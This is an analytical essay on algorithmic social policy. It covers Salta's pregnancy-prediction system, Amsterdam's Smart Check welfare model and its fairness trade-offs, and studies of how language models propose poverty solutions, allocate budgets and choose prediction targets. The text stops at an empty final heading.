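Microsoft and Salta's Ministry of Early Childhood presented their system for predicting school dropout and teenage pregnancy at an event in Buenos Aires in March 2018. The ministry published little about it, so Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio (2023), in *Predictive puericulture in Argentina*, pieced together its history from press interviews and outside reviews. In 2016 and 2017, fieldworkers visited homes, mainly in poor districts of the city of Salta, and collected data on girls and young women aged 10 to 19. They recorded each girl's age, ethnicity, country of origin, disability status and neighbourhood, how many people lived with her, whether the bathroom had hot water and whether the head of the household had dropped out of school. They also recorded whether she was pregnant or had ever been.

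The provincial governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that April that the technology could name, five or six years ahead, girls who were "86 per cent predestined to have a teenage pregnancy". El Cronista's *Sirven los algoritmos para tomar decisiones sobre políticas públicas* reported this figure as a girl's probability of becoming pregnant, which is easy to confuse with the model's accuracy. If 14 of every 100 girls in a district become pregnant as teenagers, a model that predicts no pregnancies is 86 per cent accurate but identifies nobody. An 86 per cent probability for a particular girl, by contrast, would be a very strong forecast.

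The University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory reviewed the system in July 2018. According to Hagerty and colleagues, it found that the developers had tested the model on data they had also used to train it. A model can do well on such a test by memorising cases, so the result is little evidence of how well it predicts pregnancies among girls who were not in the data. The laboratory also judged the data biased, because a family might, for example, hide a pregnancy from a visiting official.

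Its most basic criticism was that the data could not support the forecast the governor had promised, which looked years ahead, because the records showed only who had been pregnant by the day of the visit. A 19-year-old has had far more time to become pregnant than a 12-year-old, so a model could look accurate on these records largely by telling older girls from younger ones. Household size is also a doubtful warning sign, because a birth increases it.

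The ministry could fix all of this by surveying 11-year-old girls, waiting six years and testing the model on girls whose records it had kept out of the training data. The laboratory did not consider the social context. Even a technically sound model would still have raised the question of why the province wanted a list of girls.

### What the records left out

The fieldworkers collected no data on boys or men, and apparently none on contraception, sex education, abortion or sexual violence. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, likewise reports that the code published online after journalists began covering the story had no questions about contraception or sex education.

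A government can change several of these omitted factors. According to Argentina's paediatric society, the Sociedad Argentina de Pediatría, 88.3 per cent of girls under 15 who became pregnant and 77.2 per cent of those aged 15 to 19 had used no contraception. These national figures make it hard to justify leaving contraception out, though they do not prove that better access would have prevented the pregnancies, especially among the youngest girls, some of whom are victims of abuse.

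Until 2018 Salta did not provide the comprehensive sex education that a national law had required since 2007. A lesson missing from every school cannot change a ranking of individuals, just as wages that are low across a whole district cannot. In May 2018 a ten-year-old girl in Salta whose stepfather had raped her faced obstacles to getting an abortion. A model of this kind had no variable for her stepfather, though it might have flagged her because of her neighbourhood or the bathroom in her home.

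It is also unclear what was supposed to happen after the system made a prediction. Officials said the system would monitor individual cases, produce personal plans for problems such as child undernutrition and share data with other bodies. In September 2018 the World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit organisation, urged the ministry to publish a technical report, document the system's effects and explain how the model related to the causes of teenage pregnancy, but the ministry did none of these.

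Hagerty and colleagues see the system as a continuation of *puericultura*, an early twentieth-century form of eugenics in which Argentine officials closely monitored poor mothers to improve the next generation. The founder of CONIN, one of the charities involved, publicly opposed contraception and sex education, and both the governor and the minister opposed legal abortion. These views may explain what the data left out, but the evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has established how far CONIN's founder influenced the design. El Cronista reported that the programme used data from the social security agency and the social development ministry, whose records may not have covered contraception.

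Whatever the motive, the choice of columns favoured one account of the problem. *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* (Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda, 2023) uses the Salta case to argue that AI cannot be free of values even in principle. *El pediatra me dijo que estaba embarazada* ("The paediatrician told me I was pregnant") (Flores and Ferro, 2026) instead studies the life histories of adolescents in Salta who had been pregnant at 15 or younger, including their contacts with institutions. Its title raises the question of what clinics do for girls before that appointment. A ranking of girls does not provide that information.

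### A welfare check designed to be fair

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that created risk profiles. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city tried to build a fairer system.

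A caseworker in Amsterdam screens each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year. Recipients must repay money they were not entitled to, and the city also hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing such debts was the main aim, ahead of catching as many fraudsters as possible.

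The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", not debt, and it learned this from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that these labels depended on subjective judgement, as the city admitted. They also came from people who had already been selected for investigation. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

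The model used 15 traits, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each trait affects a score. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, says that one employee would check the flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

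### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

To test for bias, the city had to decide what equal treatment meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | How many applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, how many are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
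| False positive share | Of all applicants, how many does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of applicants who need no investigation, how many does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, but against everyone else by the other measures. The city decided to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations.

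Equalising the false positive share gives innocent people less protection in some groups than in others. A group's false positive share is its false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that needs no investigation. The figures in the table imply that this proportion was about 53 per cent for Dutch applicants and 40 per cent for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7 per cent, the same as the Dutch one, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. The share and the rate can both be equal across the two groups only if the groups need investigation equally often or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

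The city's correction reduced bias by one definition but increased it by another. Lighthouse Reports says this always happens, but a more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

The city first tried the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The team then changed the weights of past cases in the training data. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The gap in false positive shares nearly disappeared, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

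The team also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had a different bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals.

### What happened in the pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Internal tests had suggested that it was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and it flagged more people, although it was meant to flag fewer.

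Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low for a population with far fewer suspicious cases than the training data. Raising it would have been easy, but explaining why the bias had reversed was harder. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals.

Part of the reversal may have been chance. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, suppose the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women. A model with no underlying bias would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He wanted about 12 more months to refine and test it, but a longer pilot would have led to more people being investigated because of a model that might be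 biased.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the pilot, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected.

### Objections that a fairer model could not answer

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. Officials first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design began. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that using an algorithm on every application was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent were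 fraudulent.

The city continued with the project. The municipal web page *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, on openresearch.amsterdam, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of Smart Check, but does not mention that the council wanted the project to stop. The council could influence the list of variables but not the task itself. The elected city council had little more say, since it learned of the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin.

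No fairness measure could have settled this disagreement. If the model flagged 40 per cent of innocent applicants in every group, its false positive rates would be equal, but someone would still have to judge whether 40 per cent is too many, given what an investigation does to people and what it achieves. The computer scientist Hilde Weerts reached a similar conclusion in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she found that fairness methods can be used to measure a difference between groups but not to determine whether there is a good reason for it.

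Safeguards that apply after a decision may not help much either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal increased benefit recipients' trust in welfare AI only slightly, and they still rejected the AI.

Supporters of Smart Check can fairly reply that cancelling the algorithm did not end the checks, since caseworkers still decide whom to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, said that many of the criticisms applied to caseworkers too. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always held that view. The city says that national law obliges it to punish people, so Amsterdam could not have abolished the checks by itself.

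The city could still have assigned its data scientists to another problem. Van der Vliet and other advocates were more concerned about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant paperwork and officials' distrust. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but do not apply. Such a system might use much of the same data, but its mistakes would be far less harmful, because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary letter instead of an investigator at the door. It would also increase spending on benefits, whereas the city had expected Smart Check to save money.

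### Why funders ask for AI

Amsterdam started from a problem it already had, but many other projects start with money set aside for AI. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) analysed 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements from 23 funders, worth about $410 million in total. The funders included governments, foundations, non-profits and technology companies.

Some funders chose AI before anyone had described a problem. A UNICEF fund asked for data science or AI that would "benefit humanity", and suggested using satellite images to map schools and health centres. It did not explain who needed the maps or why. Google's AI Impact Challenge required applicants to use AI and asked about partners mainly for the implementation stage. Microsoft's AI for Earth programme set out to "demonstrate" how AI could deliver better results rather than to find out whether it does.

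Under rules like these, an organisation that wants to reduce teenage pregnancy has an incentive to look for something it can predict. If it decides the best response is to train nurses, it may have no project to submit. The typical grant lasted a year and a half. Lin and colleagues note that building relationships with a community can take months or years, so applicants may have to choose the problem before they know the people affected.

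The calls that mentioned communities usually gave them a consultative role at most, often late in the project. Lin and colleagues recommend making community members co-applicants, paying them directly and funding a period of joint work before anyone defines the problem. A few funders already do something similar. Wellcome's African mental health prize required teams to include people who had experienced mental health problems, and a related prize did not require researchers to invent a new method if that was inappropriate. Mozilla asked whether AI could help document environmental damage, instead of assuming that it could.

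The study covers only English-language documents that the researchers could find online, and it did not track which projects resulted from the funding. It is therefore better evidence of what funders ask for than of what they get. It also does not explain Smart Check, which city staff developed in the hope of saving money and treating applicants better.

### Solutionism and its older form

Evgeny Morozov's *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) popularised the term "solutionism" for this habit of treating complicated social situations as well-defined problems that the right technology can solve. One of his examples is a rubbish bin that photographs what people throw away and posts the pictures on Facebook to encourage recycling. This may well change what goes into the bin, but it frames waste as a matter of individual habits and leaves out what manufacturers produce.

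The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane makes the related argument in *Algorithmic injustice* (2021) that most proposed remedies for harmful algorithms are technical and do not start from the people harmed most. Amsterdam is a difficult case for her argument because the city did consult such people, but about a system it had already decided to develop.

Anthropologists had described the same pattern in foreign aid long before machine learning. In *The Anti-Politics Machine* (1990), James Ferguson studied a rural development project in the mountains of Lesotho that the World Bank and Canada supported from 1975. Most rural income came from men who worked in South Africa, many of them in its mines, but planners treated the country as a nation of isolated farmers who needed better techniques, roads and markets. Planners also wanted families to sell their cattle, but families kept them largely as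 savings and had good reasons not to sell. Farming advice could do little about wages and labour controls under apartheid, but a development agency could supply it. The project largely failed to transform farming, but its new road and offices extended the government's reach.

In *The Will to Improve* (2007), a study of development programmes in Indonesia, Tania Murray Li called a central part of this process "rendering technical". Experts describe a problem in terms that suit their tools. They then tend to focus on what poor people lack, such as skills, and to ignore how other people's control of land or labour keeps them poor. Salta's list of household traits fits this description closely.

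The critique is more useful for explaining failures than for identifying which technical projects are worth doing. The cash policies in the 34-country study also do not address why people are poor, but they could still prevent a great deal of hunger. Leaving out a cause does the most harm when a project replaces action on that cause or when officials stop looking for it. Technology can also make political questions more visible. Biased decisions by Amsterdam's caseworkers had received little public attention, whereas Smart Check led to council debates and an international investigation.

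### What computing can do about a badly chosen problem

Abebe and colleagues describe three useful roles for computing besides formalising social goals. It can diagnose a problem by measuring it, as Amsterdam's test of its caseworkers did. Computing experts can also rebut exaggerated claims about what technology can do. In 2017, United States immigration authorities wanted software to predict which visa applicants would contribute to society and which might commit crimes. Fifty-four experts wrote that no computational method could do this reliably, and the authorities dropped the machine-learning plan the next year. The Buenos Aires laboratory's review of the Salta system was a similar rebuttal. Finally, computing can draw new attention to an old injustice, as Smart Check did with the distrust that Dutch welfare applicants face.

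None of these roles requires anyone to deploy a system that ranks people, but they have limits. Diagnosing caseworkers' bias does not help women in Amsterdam if nobody corrects it, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject. A developer can answer a purely technical rebuttal by coming back with better data.

*Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions*, a University of Michigan white paper by Lein, Borah and colleagues, is more ambitious about what AI could do directly. It grew out of a workshop of nearly 30 researchers and concentrates on the United States. Its "top-down" proposals would help governments predict evictions and food shortages, reduce social workers' paperwork and plan public transport. Lein, Borah and colleagues ask planners to turn equity into clearly specified objectives, because projects that never state such a goal are unlikely to achieve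 it.

Some of these proposals assume that accurate predictions will lead to effective help. For example, the paper says that identifying students at risk of dropping out improves their chances because they can get support earlier. Wisconsin's early warning system is a reason for caution about this claim. The proposal to predict evictions is more convincing if an agency also has money to pay overdue rent.

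Lein and colleagues' "bottom-up" proposals address the criticism of solutionism more directly, because the people affected own the technology or help design it. The online platform Ubuntu-AI supports 400 artisans in six African countries, who are developing design and marketing tools with researchers. Anyone who wants to use an artisan's images in generative AI has to negotiate a licence with that artisan. In Ghana, researchers trained a model to tell handwoven kente cloth from machine-made imitations, and they hope to turn it into a phone app.

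The kente model has an unusually clear target, since a cloth is either handwoven or not, and it classifies the cloth rather than the weaver. However, these projects are small, and a correct label does not guarantee a sale. To find out whether the app reduces poverty, the researchers would have to track the weavers' incomes as well as the model's accuracy.

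## Language models asked how to solve poverty

In the cases so far, people decided what problem to work on. Someone who asks a language model how to solve poverty leaves part of that decision to the model, because any proposed solution to a wicked problem favours one account of its cause. The answer also depends on how the developer trained the model.

In September 2026, Peter, Simperl and Devlin published a comparison of proposals from raw models, which have learned only to continue a text, and post-trained assistants. They put 64 wordings of a question about poverty and homelessness to eight raw open models and a post-trained relative of each. They collected 50 answers to each wording from each of the 16 models, for a total of 51,200.

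### From answers to topics

The prompts combined four adjectives, four nouns and four goals. One asked for the most promising concrete pathway to solve poverty and homelessness, in a single sentence. Raw models often don't follow instructions, so they were given the start of a passage to complete instead.

GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, picked out 23,096 keywords, which were phrases of up to four words that addressed the question, such as "rent control" or "job training". Software grouped a reference set of 1,314 keywords by meaning, and the researchers corrected and named the groups to produce 64 topics. Each remaining keyword joined a topic if at least six of the 20 reference keywords closest to it in meaning belonged to that topic. In a parallel experiment on climate change, the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them.

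Some topics overlap, so a result for one topic may not cover every mention of a policy. For example, one topic is called "universal basic income" and another is called "ubi", and the "ubi" topic also includes unemployment insurance and universal child benefit.

The researchers first gave each model the same prompt repeatedly and measured how much the keywords in its answers differed in meaning. This spread was 0.71 for the raw models and 0.59 for the post-trained ones, a drop of about 17 per cent.

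To find out which topics had gained or lost, they used a mixed model, a type of regression for data that fall into groups. Its general form is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + group adjustment + β × post-trained

Here p is the probability that an answer mentions the topic, and "post-trained" is 1 for an assistant and 0 for a raw model. The group term can adjust for a wording or model family that produces the topic unusually often. β is the log-odds ratio between post-trained and raw models after that adjustment.

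In the poverty experiment, β captures more than the effect of post-training. The raw models had 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while most of the assistants had 27 to 80 billion, and some were from a newer release. The climate experiment also included assistants about the same size as the raw models. There, post-training alone reduced the diversity of answers, and larger assistants gave even less diverse answers. Post-training probably narrowed the poverty answers too, but the figures below include some effect of size.

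### What gained and what lost

| Topic | Log-odds ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | 27 |
| Reskilling | 2.4 | 11 |
| Landlord reform | −3.1 | 1/22 |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 1/27 |

Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has an odds ratio of 27 (e^3.3, where e is about 2.718). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so multiplying the odds by 27 does not make the topic 27 times more likely to appear. The change in probability depends on how common the topic was to begin with.

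| Raw models mention it in | Post-trained models mention it in | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of answers | 21% | 21 |
| 5% of answers | 59% | 12 |
| 20% of answers | 87% | 4.4 |

The starting percentages are invented, but every row has an odds ratio of 27. The same confusion is common in medicine. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives an example in which 85 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 70 per cent of the others. The odds ratio is 2.4, but treated patients are only 1.2 times as likely to survive. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* warns that readers make this mistake even when researchers word their results carefully. Peter, Simperl and Devlin also make it. Renewable energy has a log-odds ratio of 3.8 in the climate experiment, and they describe it as about 45 times more likely to appear.

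For rare topics, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities. If raw models proposed landlord reform in 2 per cent of answers, the post-trained models would almost never propose it (about 0.1 per cent of answers).

### Are the winners technical fixes?

Peter, Simperl and Devlin connect their climate results to a bias towards technical fixes that other researchers had already found in public debate. After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy much more often, and political approaches and alternative economic systems less often. Nuclear power is one exception to the pattern, because it is as technical as solar power but the post-trained open models mentioned it less often than the raw ones did.

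The wording of the questions may also have exaggerated the pattern. Every question asked for a "concrete" solution, and one assistant recommended a building made of reinforced concrete. Misreadings like this would add engineering topics to the count, though it is unclear how common they were.

The poverty results fit the technical reading less well. Reskilling fits because it treats poverty as the result of something poor people lack, the habit Li described among development experts. Landlord reform's loss also fits, because that topic includes proposals as radical as abolishing landlords. But universal basic income, which would redistribute money on a very large scale, gained more than reskilling did. Pension reform lost even though it includes the state pension, one of the most ordinary tools of a welfare state.

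Peter, Simperl and Devlin make a narrower criticism that fits better, which is that a basic income helps people pay for housing but does not directly address predatory evictions or profit-maximising landlords. An official who saw only the post-trained answers might plan a payment and overlook the rules that determine how much of it goes on rent.

The wording of the questions may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. A quarter of the wordings asked how to "guarantee sufficient income and reliable shelter for all", which comes close to defining a basic income, whereas a pension reaches only older people. If post-training mainly makes models answer the question more exactly, basic income should gain and pensions should lose, whatever the models' political leanings. Comparing the four goals would test this. If basic income gained just as much when the question was about overcoming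 "severe economic hardship", the wording would be a poor explanation.

### Is a raw model the right baseline?

The comparison treats the raw models' range of answers as the range that post-training might have preserved. The idea comes from work on "generative monoculture". *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) defines this as a significant narrowing of a model's output compared with its training data. One example is a model that writes only positive reviews of a book that had a mixed reception. The paper adds that narrowing can be useful, for instance when a model writes efficient code more often.

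Raw models also produce a lot of unhelpful text. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared a raw and a post-trained version of Llama 2 on open-ended questions, including 434 on controversial topics. GPT-4 rated the raw model's answers to the controversial questions 2.2 out of 5 for helpfulness and the post-trained model's 4.8. Content that only the raw model produced tended to be unhelpful.

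The assistant's answers were also about eleven times as long as the raw model's, and many presented both sides of a controversy where the raw model gave only one. The assistant's answers to the same question were more alike, but each contained more views. Lake and colleagues conclude that filtering and merging explain most of the apparent loss of diversity.

Merging can explain little of the poverty result, because each answer was limited to one sentence. An assistant that would normally list a basic income, job training and tenants' rights had to leave most of them out. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a longer answer would leave out. It is more informative about settings that require a single recommendation, such as an executive summary or an automated system that acts on the top suggestion.

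Filtering is harder to separate from real narrowing. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to separate the two in Olmo 3, one of the model families in the poverty experiment. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at every stage of training. By the end, two post-trained versions kept 34 and 38 per cent of the raw model's diversity of meaning. In one version, most of the loss came when it learned to imitate example answers written by just two other models.

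For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues discarded the wrong answers and measured the diversity of the rest. Correct answers becoming more alike accounted for less than 10 per cent of the lost diversity in one coding test and 83 per cent in a test of following instructions. Nobody can make the same calculation for poverty, because there is no agreed list of correct solutions for checking a proposal such as landlord reform.

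A raw model might still be a useful baseline if it reflects the variety of human opinion better than an assistant does. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this view. But a range of answers that resembles what people write can still include bad policies, and Peter, Simperl and Devlin accept that some exclusions may be desirable. Although their results show which proposals became rarer, whether each loss matters has to be argued policy by policy.

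They also did not test the strongest systems of late 2026 on poverty. The climate experiment included four newer models, mostly small or fast versions, which generally followed the same pattern but mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often. The balance of topics can therefore change between model generations.

### Dividing a national budget

Researchers can also find out what a model proposes by giving it money to allocate. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, May 2026) reports how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divided the social budgets of Spain ($390 billion) and Germany ($1.2 trillion). Each model received the same instructions, a short description of the country's problems, and a list of 12 policy areas with 72 sub-categories. Six runs for each model and country gave 48 budgets.

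Pensions make up roughly 40 to 45 per cent of actual social spending in Europe, but the models allocated them an average of only 15.3 per cent of their budgets for Spain and 14.1 per cent for Germany. They gave housing more than four times its actual share and employment about twice its actual share. For Spain, Claude allocated 25.6 per cent to pensions and GPT-4o allocated 7.9 per cent. Only Claude's budget changed much between the two countries. DeepSeek's allocation to Spanish health care ranged from 7 to 24 per cent across identical requests.

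The paper's significance tests are unreliable. It reports a test statistic of 49.5 for justice spending in Spain, but six runs from each of four models cannot produce a value above 23. The test probably counted sub-categories from the same budget as independent observations. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o on pensions is much larger than the variation between runs, so it is convincing without a test.

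Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that the models reflect public debate, where housing and youth unemployment are prominent, more than they reflect governments' accounts. That may be right, but the instructions already mentioned Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment and Germany's housing shortages. A model could have spent more on housing because the instructions described it as a problem, even if it had learned nothing from public debate.

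The comparison with actual spending also has a technical flaw. The reference shares come from statistics on pensions, health, family, unemployment, disability and housing, and their midpoints add up to 93.5 per cent. The models also had to allocate money to education, justice and the environment, so their shares were bound to fall below the reference in at least one area. The last two columns of the table correct for this by treating five comparable areas as the whole budget.

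| Area | Actual share (midpoint) | Models' average | Actual share of the five areas | Models' share of the five areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 42.5% | 15.3% | 49% | 26% |
| Health | 27.5% | 18.6% | 32% | 31% |
| Family | 9% | 5.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 5.5% | 11.2% | 6% | 19% |
| Housing | 2% | 8.7% | 2% | 15% |

On this rough calculation, the shortfalls in health and family spending nearly disappear. Pensions still get only about half their actual share, and the excess for housing and employment looks larger than before.

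Even perfect reference figures would not settle whether a model should match them. One reason to match them is that most pension spending honours promises to people who have paid contributions for decades. Cutting it by two thirds would push many retired people into poverty, so a budget that ignores these commitments is useless as a plan for next year.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest training or adjusting models to match actual budgets. This would confuse what governments spend with what they should spend, much as the students confused who would receive an organ with who should. A government that asks for advice on a housing crisis presumably suspects that its current spending is wrong. It would be better to tell the model which commitments are fixed and ask it to divide the rest.

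A budget also limits which solutions can appear. In their budgets, the models allocated generous sums to housing, while landlord reform almost vanished from the one-sentence answers. These results are compatible because changing tenancy law costs the state little and has no obvious line in a spending plan. The format matters in practice if officials adopt a model's figures. An earlier experiment cited in the paper found that people moved their own budgets towards those of a biased model.

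### What local experts would choose

A third way to assess models' answers is to compare them with expert judgement. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios about homelessness in four cities, written mostly with the help of GPT-4.1. Each scenario has four possible policies. In Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend, Indiana, two experts per city ranked the policies in ten local scenarios, and the paper compares their rankings with GPT-4.1's.

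The model's first choice matched an expert's 50 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a random pick. The two experts agreed with each other in half of the scenarios in Barcelona and Johannesburg, and in only a fifth in South Bend. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few scenarios, but the experts disagreed often enough that it is hard to call a departure from one expert's choice an error.

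GPT-4.1 and the experts differed more clearly in the kinds of policy they chose. The model tended to pick measures against immediate physical danger, while the experts more often picked ones that helped people plan their lives or belong to a community. For people living in their cars in South Bend, the model chose a monitored car park and the expert chose grants to convert buildings into stable housing. Someone facing a night outside may well prefer the car park, but a city that funded only car parks would leave people living in their cars.

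Le Coz and colleagues also simulated three Barcelona scenarios in which the model and the expert disagreed. The model's choices met the simulated homeless people's needs slightly better overall. But another language model translated each policy into changes in behaviour, so the result depends partly on that model's assumptions about what the policies do.

When experts disagree this much, asking for one best answer hides options that a reasonable official might choose. To counter this on the climate question, Peter, Simperl and Devlin asked models for 15 ideas, told them to make the ideas bolder and more varied, and only then asked for a single sentence. Some dominant topics became less frequent, but alternative economic systems remained rare. In their published example, 14 of the 15 initial ideas were physical projects, including two about concrete or cement, and only one concerned policy.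 Users who want ideas about landlords or pensions may have to ask for them specifically.

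## AI agents that choose what to measure

A ministry that likes a language model's proposal still has to evaluate it, and may also give that job to an AI agent. An agent here means a language model that can open files, write and run code, and work through many steps without new instructions. Someone who asks an agent to find the children most at risk may let it choose the target variable and the records to learn from. Two studies published in late 2026 examined such choices. One tested models working alone on data that earlier decisions had distorted, and the other tested experts working with an agent whose opinions came from a coin flip.

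### Records that past decisions have changed

When somebody calls an American child-welfare hotline, a worker decides whether to screen the case in, which opens an investigation and may bring the family counselling or home visits. A model could help by estimating which children would be in danger if nobody intervened. Harm is hard to observe, so the usual stand-in is whether someone reports the child again within six months.

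*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites estimates from Allegheny County, where workers screened in about half of the cases. If they had screened out every case, about 30 per cent of the children would have had another report, compared with about 20 per cent if they had screened in every case. The records show 25 per cent, which is not the risk under either policy.

In this problem, called decision dependency, past decisions have changed the outcomes recorded in the data. If these decisions lowered everyone's recorded risk equally, they would do little harm to a ranking, but workers concentrate on the cases that worry them. A hypothetical example with two groups of children shows what can happen.

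| Group | Risk if screened out | Risk if screened in | Share screened in so far | Recorded risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 20% | 24% |

A model trained on all the records would correctly learn the last column and rank group B as riskier. If the hotline followed that ranking, it would start screening out group A, whose recorded risk is low only because workers have been investigating those cases. The model would look accurate when tested on past records.

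In symbols, Y is 1 if there is another report and 0 if there is not, X is what the hotline knows about a child, and Y(0) is again the outcome without the intervention. The hotline wants

E[Y(0) | X]

which is 40 per cent for group A, but a model trained on all the records estimates

E[Y | X]

which is 20 per cent. The Kenyan cash trial avoided this problem because it included villages without grants. A hotline can partly make up for the lack of such a comparison by training only on the cases it screened out. With T = 0 for those cases,

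E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This holds under two conditions. Workers must have screened out at least some children of every kind, and among children with the same recorded traits, the decision must be unrelated to how they would have fared. The second condition fails if, for example, workers screen in cases where the caller sounds frightened but don't record it. The screened-out children would then be safer than the others with the same recorded traits, so the model would underestimate the risk.

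### What the models wrote

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models notice this problem. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a dataset and ten sample rows, and asked for Python code to build a prediction model. The datasets covered child welfare, enrolment in a health care management programme, and job training. In each case, the intended target was the outcome without the intervention.

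The requests came in seven versions with different amounts of guidance, and each model answered each version 30 times per dataset. The table shows how often the code used the intended target for three of the versions. The older models date from before September 2026.

| Guidance | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
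| Plain description of the setting | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of the setting | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even without guidance, the models had enough information to spot the problem. The child-welfare request stated that families screened in had received investigations and services, and it asked for a model of repeat reports to "inform future screening decisions". But the request also named the column to predict, so the person who wrote it would have made the first mistake, and a model that predicted that column was following instructions.

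The employment data come from a job-training study that researchers have used for decades to teach and test methods for this problem. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on employment because they had seen that literature in training. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newer models, chose the right target in all 30 employment responses but in only 7 of 30 child-welfare responses. An agency with an unfamiliar dataset should probably expect results closer to those for child welfare.

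The 2 per cent for health care is less alarming than it looks, because fewer than 1 per cent of the patients in those data had enrolled in the programme. If the programme halved the costs of 1 per cent of the patients in some group, the recorded average for that group would be only half a per cent too low. The error could still matter for the sickest patients if they made up most of those enrolled. Correcting it would not solve the older problem that cost is a poor proxy for health need.

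When given a plain description of the setting, the newer models almost always wrote suitable code. But the description mentioned that screening "may have protective effects" and that the finished model should not need to know the screening decision, and an analyst who thinks to include these details has already noticed most of the problem. The result is encouraging for experts who want to save time on coding, but less so for an agency that uses an AI agent because it has no such expert.

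### When the explanation and the code disagree

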